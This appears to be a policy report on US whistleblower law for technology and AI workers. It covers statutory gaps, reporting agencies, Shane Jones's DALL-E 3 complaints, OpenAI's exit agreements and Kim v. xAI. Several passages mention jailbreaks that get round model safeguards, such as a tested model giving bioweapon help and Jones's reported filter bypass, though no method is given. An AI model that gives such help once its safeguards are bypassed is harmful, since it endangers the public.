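# Whistleblower Protections for Technology Workers: Gaps in Current Law and the Case for a Dedicated Channel to Government

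## Why technology workers have few places to report harmful practices

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organization to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower law determines whether the employer may punish that person for reporting. In the United States, protection depends on the industry and the subject of the report, and people who build software and artificial intelligence (AI) systems are quite often unprotected.

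Under at-will employment, the American default, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. An engineer who is fired for telling a regulator that her company's product is dangerous has a legal claim only if her case fits an exception to this rule. Legislatures have written many exceptions, and courts in many states have added one for dismissals that violate a clear public policy set by law. *Whistleblower Rights and Protections*, Hesch's law article on the federal statutes, describes how at-will employees who spoke out risked losing their jobs and then being permanently blacklisted in their industry. Fear of blacklisting persists. In *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reports one specialist's view that workers may expect some trouble at their own company but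 that exclusion from their whole field is the greater harm.

### The four questions

Every whistleblower law specifies who it protects, what they must report and to whom to be protected, and what remedy they have if the employer retaliates. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm to a worker because of a report. A report that meets the law's conditions is called a protected disclosure.

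One example of whistleblower protection is the antitrust provision that Congress added in 2020, which is reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*. It protects a company's employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents when they report what they reasonably believe to be an antitrust violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. They may report to the federal government, a supervisor, or someone else in the company with authority to investigate. If the company retaliates, the worker has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and may go to federal court if the Secretary has not decided within 180 days of the complaint.

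Other statutes vary widely. A 1980 law on asbestos in schools protects employees of school authorities who tell the public about "any asbestos problem" in a building, even if no one broke a law. Some laws protect only disclosures to Congress or an inspector general. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises the House of Representatives on dealing with whistleblowers. Its *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* lists deadlines for retaliation claims that range from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. One statute forbids retaliation against intelligence staff but gives them no way to seek relief. Most laws cover only what an employer does to someone's employment, not a defamation suit against the whistleblower or a company investigation that drags on for years without ending in a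 dismissal.

### No general law, and none for technology

No federal statute answers the four questions for all private-sector workers. Congress has legislated industry by industry, often after something went wrong. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, traces these laws from nuclear energy in 1978 through federal employees in 1989 and airlines in 2000 to Wall Street in 2010. Railroad workers and people who pack and transport food also have statutes. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that technology workers have no dedicated statute. This was still true in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reviewed pending bills that would change it.

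State laws fill some of the gaps in federal protection. A Congressional Research Service memo that GAO describes has more than 1,400 entries for state anti-retaliation provisions, but that count is a little misleading because most of the provisions also apply only to a particular trade or subject. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain workers at the largest AI developers.

Technology workers can still try to use laws written for other purposes, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers workplace hazards, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers fraud against shareholders of public companies. But they must then describe an engineering problem as a workplace injury or a securities violation, and judges do not always accept the description. Hammer and Zuckerman, two lawyers who represent security staff, described two such cases in Bloomberg Law in early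 2021. In the first, an employee had pressed his company about access authorization and server stability, and later argued that these weaknesses could have led to inaccurate financial reports. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect him because his warnings did not relate to any of the laws the act lists. That December, a Labor Department judge ruled the same way on another worker's reports about privacy and cybersecurity. Hammer and Zuckerman concede that both rulings depended on their specific facts and that similar warnings might succeed elsewhere, but a worker deciding whether to speak cannot count on that.

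### Dangerous but legal

Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many harmful technology practices are legal, if only because no law yet addresses them.

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* uses the example of a company whose internal tests show that its model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around the safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a safety tester takes the results to the government. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, is strong because it covers reports about a breach of any federal, state or local law, whether the worker makes them to an agency or inside the company. But it does not protect the tester unless the release itself broke a law or regulation. SB 53 now fills part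 of this gap, for some staff and for catastrophic risks.

Company safety policies do not close the gap either. Many AI developers publish rules for testing a model before release, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) points out that a company that ignores its own rules may not be breaking any existing law. Trade-secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, a federal statute has given workers immunity for disclosing a trade secret to a government official in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester in the example might therefore lose her job and face a lawsuit over the test results.

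Illinois protects any employee who reports an employer's activity and believes in good faith that it poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has similar wording but covers only government employees. So a civil servant who tests AI models for a federal agency can be protected for giving a warning that would leave someone doing the same job at a company unprotected.

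The narrower rule is easier to apply, because a worker, an employer and a judge can all look up whether a law exists, whereas competent engineers disagree about what is dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. These are good reasons to be careful about public disclosures, but they apply much less to a confidential report to a government office, which is what the tester wanted to make. Courts have also been judging danger for decades under the "substantial and specific" test for federal employees, and according to Sayidali and colleagues they have not required a looming catastrophe before someone may speak.

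### The bodies a worker might try

Technology workers need somewhere to report harmful practices, even when the law protects them. Several public bodies will accept their reports, but each can act on only part of the problem, and no federal agency has a clear mandate to receive warnings about unsafe software or AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is probably the closest fit for a technology worker's report. It takes tips through an online portal, where they can be anonymous, and it can bring a case against a company that misleads its customers, which could include misleading them about safety. The FTC does not resolve individual reports but adds them to a database that investigators search for patterns. Consumer fraud dominates the database, and the largest category in 2024 was imposter scams, with 845,806 reports. GAO found that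 the FTC has no statutory authority to protect people from retaliation, and that the Labor Department is not authorized to take retaliation complaints over disclosures to the FTC. FTC officials did say that some retaliation might break laws they enforce, depending on the circumstances. Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan tried to close this gap with a bill described in Zuckerman Law's *FTC Whistleblower Act Would Reward and Protect Whistleblowing About Data Privacy Misconduct* (2021). They later requested GAO's study, which found in March 2026 that the gap remained.

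The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is far better equipped. It pays rewards, accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer, and penalizes companies that obstruct reports. But it enforces securities law, so it can act on a dangerous product only if, for instance, the company misled investors about it. The SEC can fine a company for retaliating, but the worker must sue separately for reinstatement or lost pay. From the start of its whistleblower program in 2011 to November 2024, it brought 32 actions over attempts to impede reports and five over retaliation.

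In December 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) asked engineers and data scientists to report discrimination and other misconduct in financial companies' algorithms, with mortgage underwriting as its main example. It had rebuilt its whistleblower webpage after testing designs with technology workers, and technologists and fair-lending experts on its staff were to review credible tips. Among these agencies, this is the closest thing to a federal channel for technology workers, but it is limited to violations of consumer financial law. The bureau invited tips from contractors, vendors and competitors, but the protection it cited, from the Dodd-Frank Act, covers employees of firms that provide consumer financial products and services. The bureau has since archived the request with a warning that the information may be out of date, though the legal protection comes from the act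 and does not depend on the webpage.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, enforces the whistleblower provisions of more than 20 federal statutes. It usually becomes involved after a technology worker has been fired, and it investigates the firing but leaves the product to whichever agency regulates it, if one does. OSHA can act only under one of those statutes, and it does not accept anonymous retaliation complaints because it has to examine what happened to a particular employee. In fiscal year 2023, it recorded 891 outcomes favorable to workers. Of these, 868 were settlements, and in the other 23 OSHA found reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated.

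Technology workers can report any practice to Congress, legal or not. *Whistleblowing 101*, from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, explains that members can investigate, change the law and attract publicity. The Signals Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* (2024) credits insiders with bringing about the January 2024 Senate hearing at which five social media chief executives testified about harm to children. But Congress cannot order a product off the market without passing a law. It also has no single office that takes these reports, and the Ombuds office cannot receive disclosures. The Ombuds office's *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress* suggests that whistleblowers summarize their concerns without handing over documents barred from release, and give staff a list of documents to request. Various laws forbid retaliation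 for informing Congress, but the office describes the risks as serious.

State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection laws, so they can pursue a technology company for deceiving residents about what it sells. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects a worker who reports a suspected violation to the attorney general. Protection in other states varies, and in most it depends on whether the practice was illegal.

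### Shane Jones and the image generator

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, approached several of these bodies within about three months. He contacted them about DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, and Copilot Designer, the Microsoft product built on it.

In early December 2023, Jones found what he considered a way around DALL·E 3's safeguards against violent and disturbing images. He told his managers, who sent him to Microsoft's internal security reporting system. He was told the same day that the problem did not seem to affect Microsoft's own network or accounts and that he should try OpenAI's website. The reply included the line "I am proceeding with case closure." GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3* reports that Jones wrote to OpenAI on December 9 and heard nothing. On December 14 he posted an open letter on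 LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model. His manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted at once and would explain why. Jones deleted it and says he never received an explanation.

On January 30, 2024, days after fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread online, Jones wrote to Washington's two senators, a representative and the state attorney general. He asked for an inquiry and for a government system for reporting and tracking AI risks, with assurance that employees could use it without fear of retaliation. Microsoft and OpenAI responded that they had investigated and that his technique did not bypass their safety filters. None of the offices he had written to was responsible for determining who was right, so outsiders were left with his word against the companies'.

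By March Jones was relying less on the disputed vulnerability and more on what Copilot Designer produced from innocent requests. The prompt "car accident" sometimes yielded a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, he supplied more than 200 images and asked for independent investigations, including one into the deleted post. He also described the company's channel for reporting AI problems as an email address that reached five employees and issued no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him that reports sent there about the product were not forwarded to its team.

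Jones also wrote to the FTC the same day, complaining instead about Microsoft's marketing. The FTC can act on misleading marketing, but not on an ugly image alone. Jones wrote that Microsoft was promoting the tool as safe for everyone, including children, while aware of these faults. Microsoft had declined to change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He asked only that the agency help educate the public and work with companies on disclosure.

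The board committee had the most direct power, since it could have pressed management to withdraw the product. The FTC could have opened a deception case, and the attorney general could have examined the marketing under state law. The lawmakers could have questioned Microsoft in public, and staff of the Senate Commerce Committee did meet Jones in February. O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that the FTC confirmed it had received his letter and declined further comment. Jones had told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection as one if he needed it. It is hard to say which federal statute would have protected him. Writing to the FTC did not in itself protect him, and Sarbanes-Oxley would have required him to connect lewd and violent pictures to a fraud on Microsoft's shareholders.

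By March 8, two days after the letters and the first press reports about them, Copilot Designer was refusing several of the prompts Jones had complained about, including those for teenagers with assault rifles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). It still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Microsoft said it was continuously monitoring and adjusting its filters. The timing suggests that news coverage prompted changes that three months of internal reports had not, although the FTC generally investigates in private and could hardly have had anything to show so soon.

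## OpenAI's exit agreements and the contracts that keep workers quiet

Microsoft got Shane Jones to delete his open letter with just a message from a manager. Employers can also use contracts to keep workers quiet, and these can bind workers for decades after they leave. The best-documented example in AI is the exit paperwork that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used until May 2024.

### The 2024 dispute

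OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity units that vest, or become the worker's property, after a set period. People in the technology industry tend to regard vested equity much as they regard salary already paid. From 2019, however, OpenAI's documents required departing employees to sign a general release, which gives up legal claims against the company, within 60 days or lose their vested units. The release came with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize OpenAI. According to the first report on these terms, published by Vox on May 17, 2024, and quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the ban on criticism lasted for life, and a former employee would violate the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed.

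Documents that former employees gave Vox show how OpenAI obtained signatures. In two cases, employees had seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity." Another employee refused the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed the threat and told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company's staff can sell their equity. He would have kept equity worth a great deal on paper but had no obvious way to sell it.

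Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, refused to sign. He risked losing about $2 million in equity, according to Time, and estimated that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticize OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

On May 18, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologized for the provision and wrote that he had not known about it. Vox then published the documents, and Gizmodo reported that they suggested he had known, since he and other senior executives had signed some of them. Altman's signature was on incorporation papers from April 2023 that let the company reduce a dismissed worker's vested units to zero at its sole discretion, though a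 signature does not prove that he had read every clause.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, later accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov made the accusation in a declaration for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief, partly because it contained factual assertions, and did not test the accusation.

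On May 23, OpenAI told former employees in a memo described by NBC Los Angeles that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses and to drop them from its standard papers. It made an exception for mutual clauses, under which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price in tender offers and that the company did not expect this to change. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the retreat to media coverage, since the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

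### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

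1. No agreement may forbid criticism about risks, and no company may punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. Current and former employees should have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. The company should support open criticism, including criticism in public, so long as employees protect trade secrets.
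4. The company should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand requires the most of companies, because it covers information they have a legitimate interest in keeping secret. The signatories limited it by accepting that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. But the letter does not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and employees and employers would probably disagree about both.

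OpenAI announced that it was removing its non-disparagement agreements 12 days before the letter, so the timing does not support the claim in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) that the letter led to their removal. The change met much of the letter's first demand and left the other three open.

The letter names no product or incident. Kokotajlo was blunter in a New York Times interview, quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, where he accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can). Confidentiality obligations may explain the letter's lack of detail, but readers still could not check whether the signatories' fears were justified.

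### The SEC complaint and Rule 21F-17

ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a July 1, 2024, letter to the SEC chair on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. The letter referred to a formal complaint. According to Wilson and colleagues, the complaint alleged that OpenAI imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made employees give up the rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required them to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

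The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011. The rule forbids any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015, in the first case under the rule, the SEC fined the engineering contractor KBR $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could be disciplined or fired if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC penalized KBR for the statement's wording, though it knew of no one whom the statement had stopped from reporting.

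The rule also applies to private companies, and several leading AI developers grew very large while still private. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff waive any SEC whistleblower award. The allegations against OpenAI resemble both cases. If they are accurate, the company had a serious problem under the rule even if it never enforced the agreements.

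Senator Chuck Grassley pursued the same point in an August letter to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, how many times since 2023 employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and what OpenAI decided each time. No employee should need the company's permission to report a securities violation to the SEC. In June 2025, Wilson and colleagues described the complaint as unresolved.

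Even a successful complaint would help only some workers, because Rule 21F-17 protects only reports of possible securities law violations. A safety tester could argue that her company misled investors by breaking its public safety commitments. But Wilson and colleagues point out that a company with no such commitments could build a dangerous model without giving its staff anything to report under the rule. The fines are also small for companies of this size. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when the dispute began, so a fine like KBR's $130,000 would have had little effect on it.

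### Nondisclosure and the trade-secret immunity

A nondisclosure agreement bars workers from revealing confidential information, usually from their first day on the job until long after they leave. Bloomberg notes that these agreements are standard at many technology companies, and courts generally enforce them. California prohibits employers from adopting any rule that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the government.

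The main federal limit on these contracts is 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It gives people immunity from federal and state trade-secret claims when they confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to a government official or a lawyer. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. Employers must mention it in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information. If they leave it out, they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade-secret suit.

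Katyal (2026), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article first published in 2019, argues that technology workers should use this provision much more. Her concern is discrimination by algorithms. People rejected by an algorithm often do not know why, and trade-secret law keeps them from examining the code, but employees can see how the system works and what data it was trained on. She cites figures attributing nearly 40 percent of initial fraud detections to employee tips, compared with 16.5 percent to internal audits. One of her examples is Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests and kept the software secret for years. An engineer who knew of something similar today could take the code to a regulator or a lawyer without being liable for disclosing the trade secret.

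Katyal also likes how broad the phrase "violation of law" is. Sarbanes-Oxley covers only specified kinds of wrongdoing, but the immunity could extend to unfair or deceptive practices under the Federal Trade Commission Act, or to breaches of privacy statutes. And because the recipients of a report must keep the secret, reporting it need not destroy the secret's commercial value.

She acknowledges that the immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics, watchdog groups or the public, while a comparable European Union directive allows some public disclosure of wrongdoing. The immunity also does not protect against claims under the federal computer-misuse statute. She also notes that code alone may reveal little, because an algorithm's effects depend on the data it processes, and that a company might respond by letting fewer employees see sensitive systems. The immunity has two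 further limits. It is a defense to a lawsuit, so it does not stop the employer from firing the worker, and its text refers to trade-secret law without mentioning claims for breach of contract.

Companies have legitimate reasons to want confidentiality. A training method can be expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and a description of how a safeguard works may help someone defeat it. Wilson and colleagues answer that a worker can often report a finding of substantial risk without revealing the method behind it, and can give any necessary secrets to officials alone. This seems right for most reports, although an official who wants to verify a test result may well need the details. The need to protect such information justifies nondisclosure agreements much better than it justifies a lifelong ban on criticism.

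### Non-disparagement, equity and arbitration

A non-disparagement clause can forbid a former employee to express an opinion based entirely on public information. OpenAI's exit papers defined disparagement so broadly that a researcher might have wondered whether it covered comparing the company's models unfavorably with a competitor's. Since 2022, California has barred separation agreements that stop workers from discussing unlawful workplace conduct such as harassment. It also requires employers to give workers at least five business days to consult a lawyer, a minimum that OpenAI's seven-day deadline would barely meet. But that law was written to address mistreatment of workers, and it does not protect a former employee who warns about a lawful but dangerous model.

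Equity clawbacks pressure departing employees to sign exit agreements. There is a good argument that OpenAI's version was unenforceable, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and the company was offering people only what they already owned. OpenAI could have answered that staff had agreed when they were hired to sign a general release on leaving. But releasing legal claims is different from promising lifelong silence, and a court might have had to decide whether agreeing to sign a release implied agreeing to stay silent. The threat to exclude people from tender offers would have been harder to challenge, since it did not formally take away their equity.

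Unvested equity is a more ordinary incentive that companies legitimately use to keep staff, but it can also discourage people from speaking. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. He had worked there for four months, and the company's stock begins to vest at six. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Someone whose savings are mostly company stock has a financial reason to protect the valuation, even if no contract mentions criticism.

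Forced arbitration limits what workers can do after retaliation. The worker agrees, usually when hired, to bring any future dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearing is generally closed and the grounds for appeal are narrow. Federal law has favored enforcing these clauses since 1925, with exceptions that include sexual harassment claims and retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. An arbitration clause does not stop anyone from reporting to an agency or the agency from investigating, but it can keep other workers from learning about the case. Wilson and colleagues describe how several whistleblowers at Boeing had each seen safety hazards but did not know about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss them individually. The pending federal AI bill would bar such clauses for the retaliation claims it creates.

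### Why a void clause still works

An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet as long as nobody challenges it in court. Suppose a lawyer tells a departing researcher with $2 million in vested units that the ban on criticism is 90 percent likely to be void. Speaking out still carries an expected loss of $200,000, before legal fees, and the researcher bears all of it while other people benefit from the warning. The company risks much less, because if it loses, it must hand over equity it already owed, and its other former employees may never hear about the case.

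The OpenAI papers made a court test especially unlikely. Workers had only a week to find a lawyer who understood private-company equity, and because they could not acknowledge the agreement, they could hardly consult one another or share the cost of a lawsuit. Most workers who received the papers signed them.

Some workers never consult a lawyer. In an anonymous survey of AI employees that Wilson and colleagues quote, one respondent knew of no government whistleblower mechanism and believed that using one "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed." That belief was probably wrong for a report of suspected lawbreaking. Wilson and colleagues do not say how many people shared it, but a company benefits from such a mistake without having to threaten anyone. The SEC's approach in the KBR case helps here because the agency can act against an agreement's wording before any worker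 has to risk money by defying it.

### Company-run reporting lines

AI companies offer their own reporting lines as an alternative to outside disclosure. There is a sound case for these lines, because colleagues can understand a technical problem quickly, fix it before release and keep the details secret. Katyal cites the legal scholar Orly Lobel, who found that most people are reluctant to report misconduct to an outside agency. Lobel proposes that workers report internally first, then go outside if the company does not respond.

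The leading developers have published quite different amounts about their arrangements:

- **OpenAI** released its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It lets employees report to managers or to the company's legal and human resources staff, or anonymously through a hotline.
- **Anthropic** promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its models, that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. Reports about that executive would go to the board. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not prevent people from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause existed.
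- **Google DeepMind** staff can use the channels in Google's public code of conduct, and **Meta** has a similar code. Both codes allow anonymous reports and forbid retaliation, but they deal with misconduct in general and were not designed for warnings about AI models.
- **xAI**, Musk's AI company, stated in its August 2025 risk management framework that employees have whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

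The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in July 2025, including these five. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the press exposed its exit agreements. Such grades measure what companies disclose, not how many reports they received or what they did about them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for some safety reports.

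Publishing a policy does not settle what happens to a worker who reports concerns outside the company. Wilson and colleagues noted OpenAI's statement that it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies. They doubted that OpenAI was promising not to punish people for making them, and the statement did not seem to cover disclosures to Congress. Most of the people who receive internal reports work for the company, and the board that oversees them may also want the product released.

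The survey responses suggest that some employees expect retaliation less overt than dismissal. One anticipated "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. Another thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel. These are individual comments, and people with grievances may be more likely to answer such a survey.

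A dismissal can discourage other employees from using an internal reporting line even when the reason for it is in dispute. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues have little way of knowing which account is true when they decide whether to report their own concerns.

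## Kim v. xAI and the weakness of retaliation claims under at-will employment

A worker who believes her employer dismissed her for speaking up can sue for retaliation. She has to prove several things, and the employer can win by rebutting any one of them. Devin Kim's suit against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and its parent company, SpaceX, raises most of the difficulties an AI engineer would face in such a case.

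### What Kim alleges

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and worked on post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a trained model behaves. He later led work on research tools for Grok's development. He sued on June 9, 2026, in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary of the complaint by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, lists discrimination, misinformation and weapons as the subjects of his warnings.

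*xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, gives Kim's account of his dismissal. Kim says Elon Musk expected xAI to test its models properly, but his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. He says Ba fired him abruptly in September 2025, just before Kim was due to brief the company's leaders on AI safety. Kim accuses both companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. He says he forfeited equity, and he seeks compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully.

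No court has made findings on these allegations. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and press reports through October 2026 mention no ruling and no explanation from either company of why Kim lost his job.

Both sides appeared at a New York City Council hearing on October 16. SpaceX had missed an earlier hearing, and the council had subpoenaed it. Kim said that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training in his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that he also claimed the company had pressed him to bypass safety features and that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. The company's witness, government affairs manager Gabriela Castillo Madrid, said under oath that she did not know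 about his dismissal or his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed this was a lie. Castillo Madrid's testimony neither confirmed nor contradicted Kim's account of why Ba fired him.

### Whether the warnings were protected

Kim must first show that he made a protected disclosure. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers reports of lawbreaking made inside a company, so his complaints to his supervisors can qualify. He needs to prove only that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI had broken the law, not that it actually had.

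Whether the content of his warnings is protected is a harder question. The complaint asserts that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts." The word "unlawful" matters because a warning that Grok is merely dangerous would probably fall outside section 1102.5.

Kim's most alarming warning may therefore be his weakest in court. He told the council that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. The federal ban on teaching people to make explosives applies only to someone who intends the information to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. A company that releases a chatbot with weak safeguards would seldom meet that condition. His warnings about discrimination could be easier to connect to a statute, because civil rights law restricts how businesses treat employees and customers, though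 much depends on what he said at the time. xAI could also argue that he predicted violations rather than reporting any that had occurred.

Two other provisions of Section 1102.5 might help Kim. One protects an employee who refuses to take part in illegal activity, which could cover the alleged pressure to bypass safety features if bypassing them would have broken the law. The other forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes "may disclose" a violation, so the statute can apply even when an employer fires a worker the day before a presentation, as long as the presentation would have concerned lawbreaking.

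Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) notes that Kim's claims came months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. A court will judge his warnings by what he reasonably believed when he gave them, though the uproar may make them look prescient. SB 53 does not help him because it took effect after xAI dismissed him.

### Reports that are part of the job

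AI safety staff face a further difficulty because their job is to report problems. Lawyers call such reports "duty speech." An employer can argue that a tester who writes up a dangerous result is doing ordinary work, not whistleblowing.

Some courts have accepted this argument. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director lost her job after warning her company that it might be breaking wage law. A federal appeals court held that federal wage law's ban on retaliation did not protect her, because monitoring compliance was part of her role and she had not stepped outside it to oppose the company. Under that reasoning, a receptionist who gave the same warning could have had a stronger claim than she did.

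California's legislature rejected this approach. Since 2014, section 1102.5 has protected disclosures "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties." In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. That ruling matters at AI companies, where a manager has often seen a bad test result before anyone reports it.

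A practical problem remains even in California. A safety tester may file dozens of reports a year, most about faults that break no law. If the company dismisses her, she must pick out the reports that alleged something illegal and connect one of them to the dismissal. A message that reads "the model fails 12 percent of our weapons tests" is good engineering, but a judge could not tell from it that the writer suspected anything illegal.

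Contractors have a more basic problem because section 1102.5 protects employees. Some people companies call contractors count as employees under California's fairly strict classification rules, but they may have to litigate their status before a court considers what they reported. Genuinely independent testers and auditors generally fall outside the statute. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the OnLabor blog, notes that SB 53 also excludes contractors.

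### The public-policy exception

The other common route for a dismissed worker is the public-policy exception, a court-made rule against dismissals that violate a clear policy set by law. California's leading case is *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980). Gordon Tameny said the oil company had fired him for refusing to join a scheme to fix gasoline prices. The California Supreme Court allowed him to sue in tort, the branch of law that deals with wrongful injuries. Unlike a contract claim, a tort claim let him seek damages for emotional distress and, if the company had behaved badly enough, punitive damages.

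California courts have since limited the exception to policies that benefit the public at large and are found in a constitutional provision, statute or regulation. An engineer cannot rely on her own ethical views, a professional code or a company's published safety commitments. A *Tameny* claim may reach slightly further than section 1102.5 because an employer can act against the policy behind a statute without violating the statute itself. Kim might argue, for instance, that laws against biological weapons express a policy against helping people build them. It is uncertain whether a judge would apply that policy to a chatbot's safeguards.

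Courts in other states have been much less willing to help. The closest precedent for an engineer who warns about a legal product is probably *Geary v. United States Steel*, which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided in 1974. George Geary sold steel tubing to the oil and gas industry. He believed a new product was inadequately tested and dangerous, and he took his objections past his immediate superiors to a vice president. By his account, the company reconsidered and withdrew the product, then fired him. The court assumed all this was true and still ruled against him. It noted that he was not an expert in product safety and that his job did not include judging it, and it worried about the disruption if employees could bypass their managers.

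Texas recognizes only a narrow public-policy exception to at-will employment. Under *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a worker must prove that the employer dismissed him solely for refusing to commit an illegal act that carries criminal penalties. The exception does not protect someone who reports a crime without having been told to commit one. The claim can also fail if the employer had a legitimate reason for the dismissal as well.

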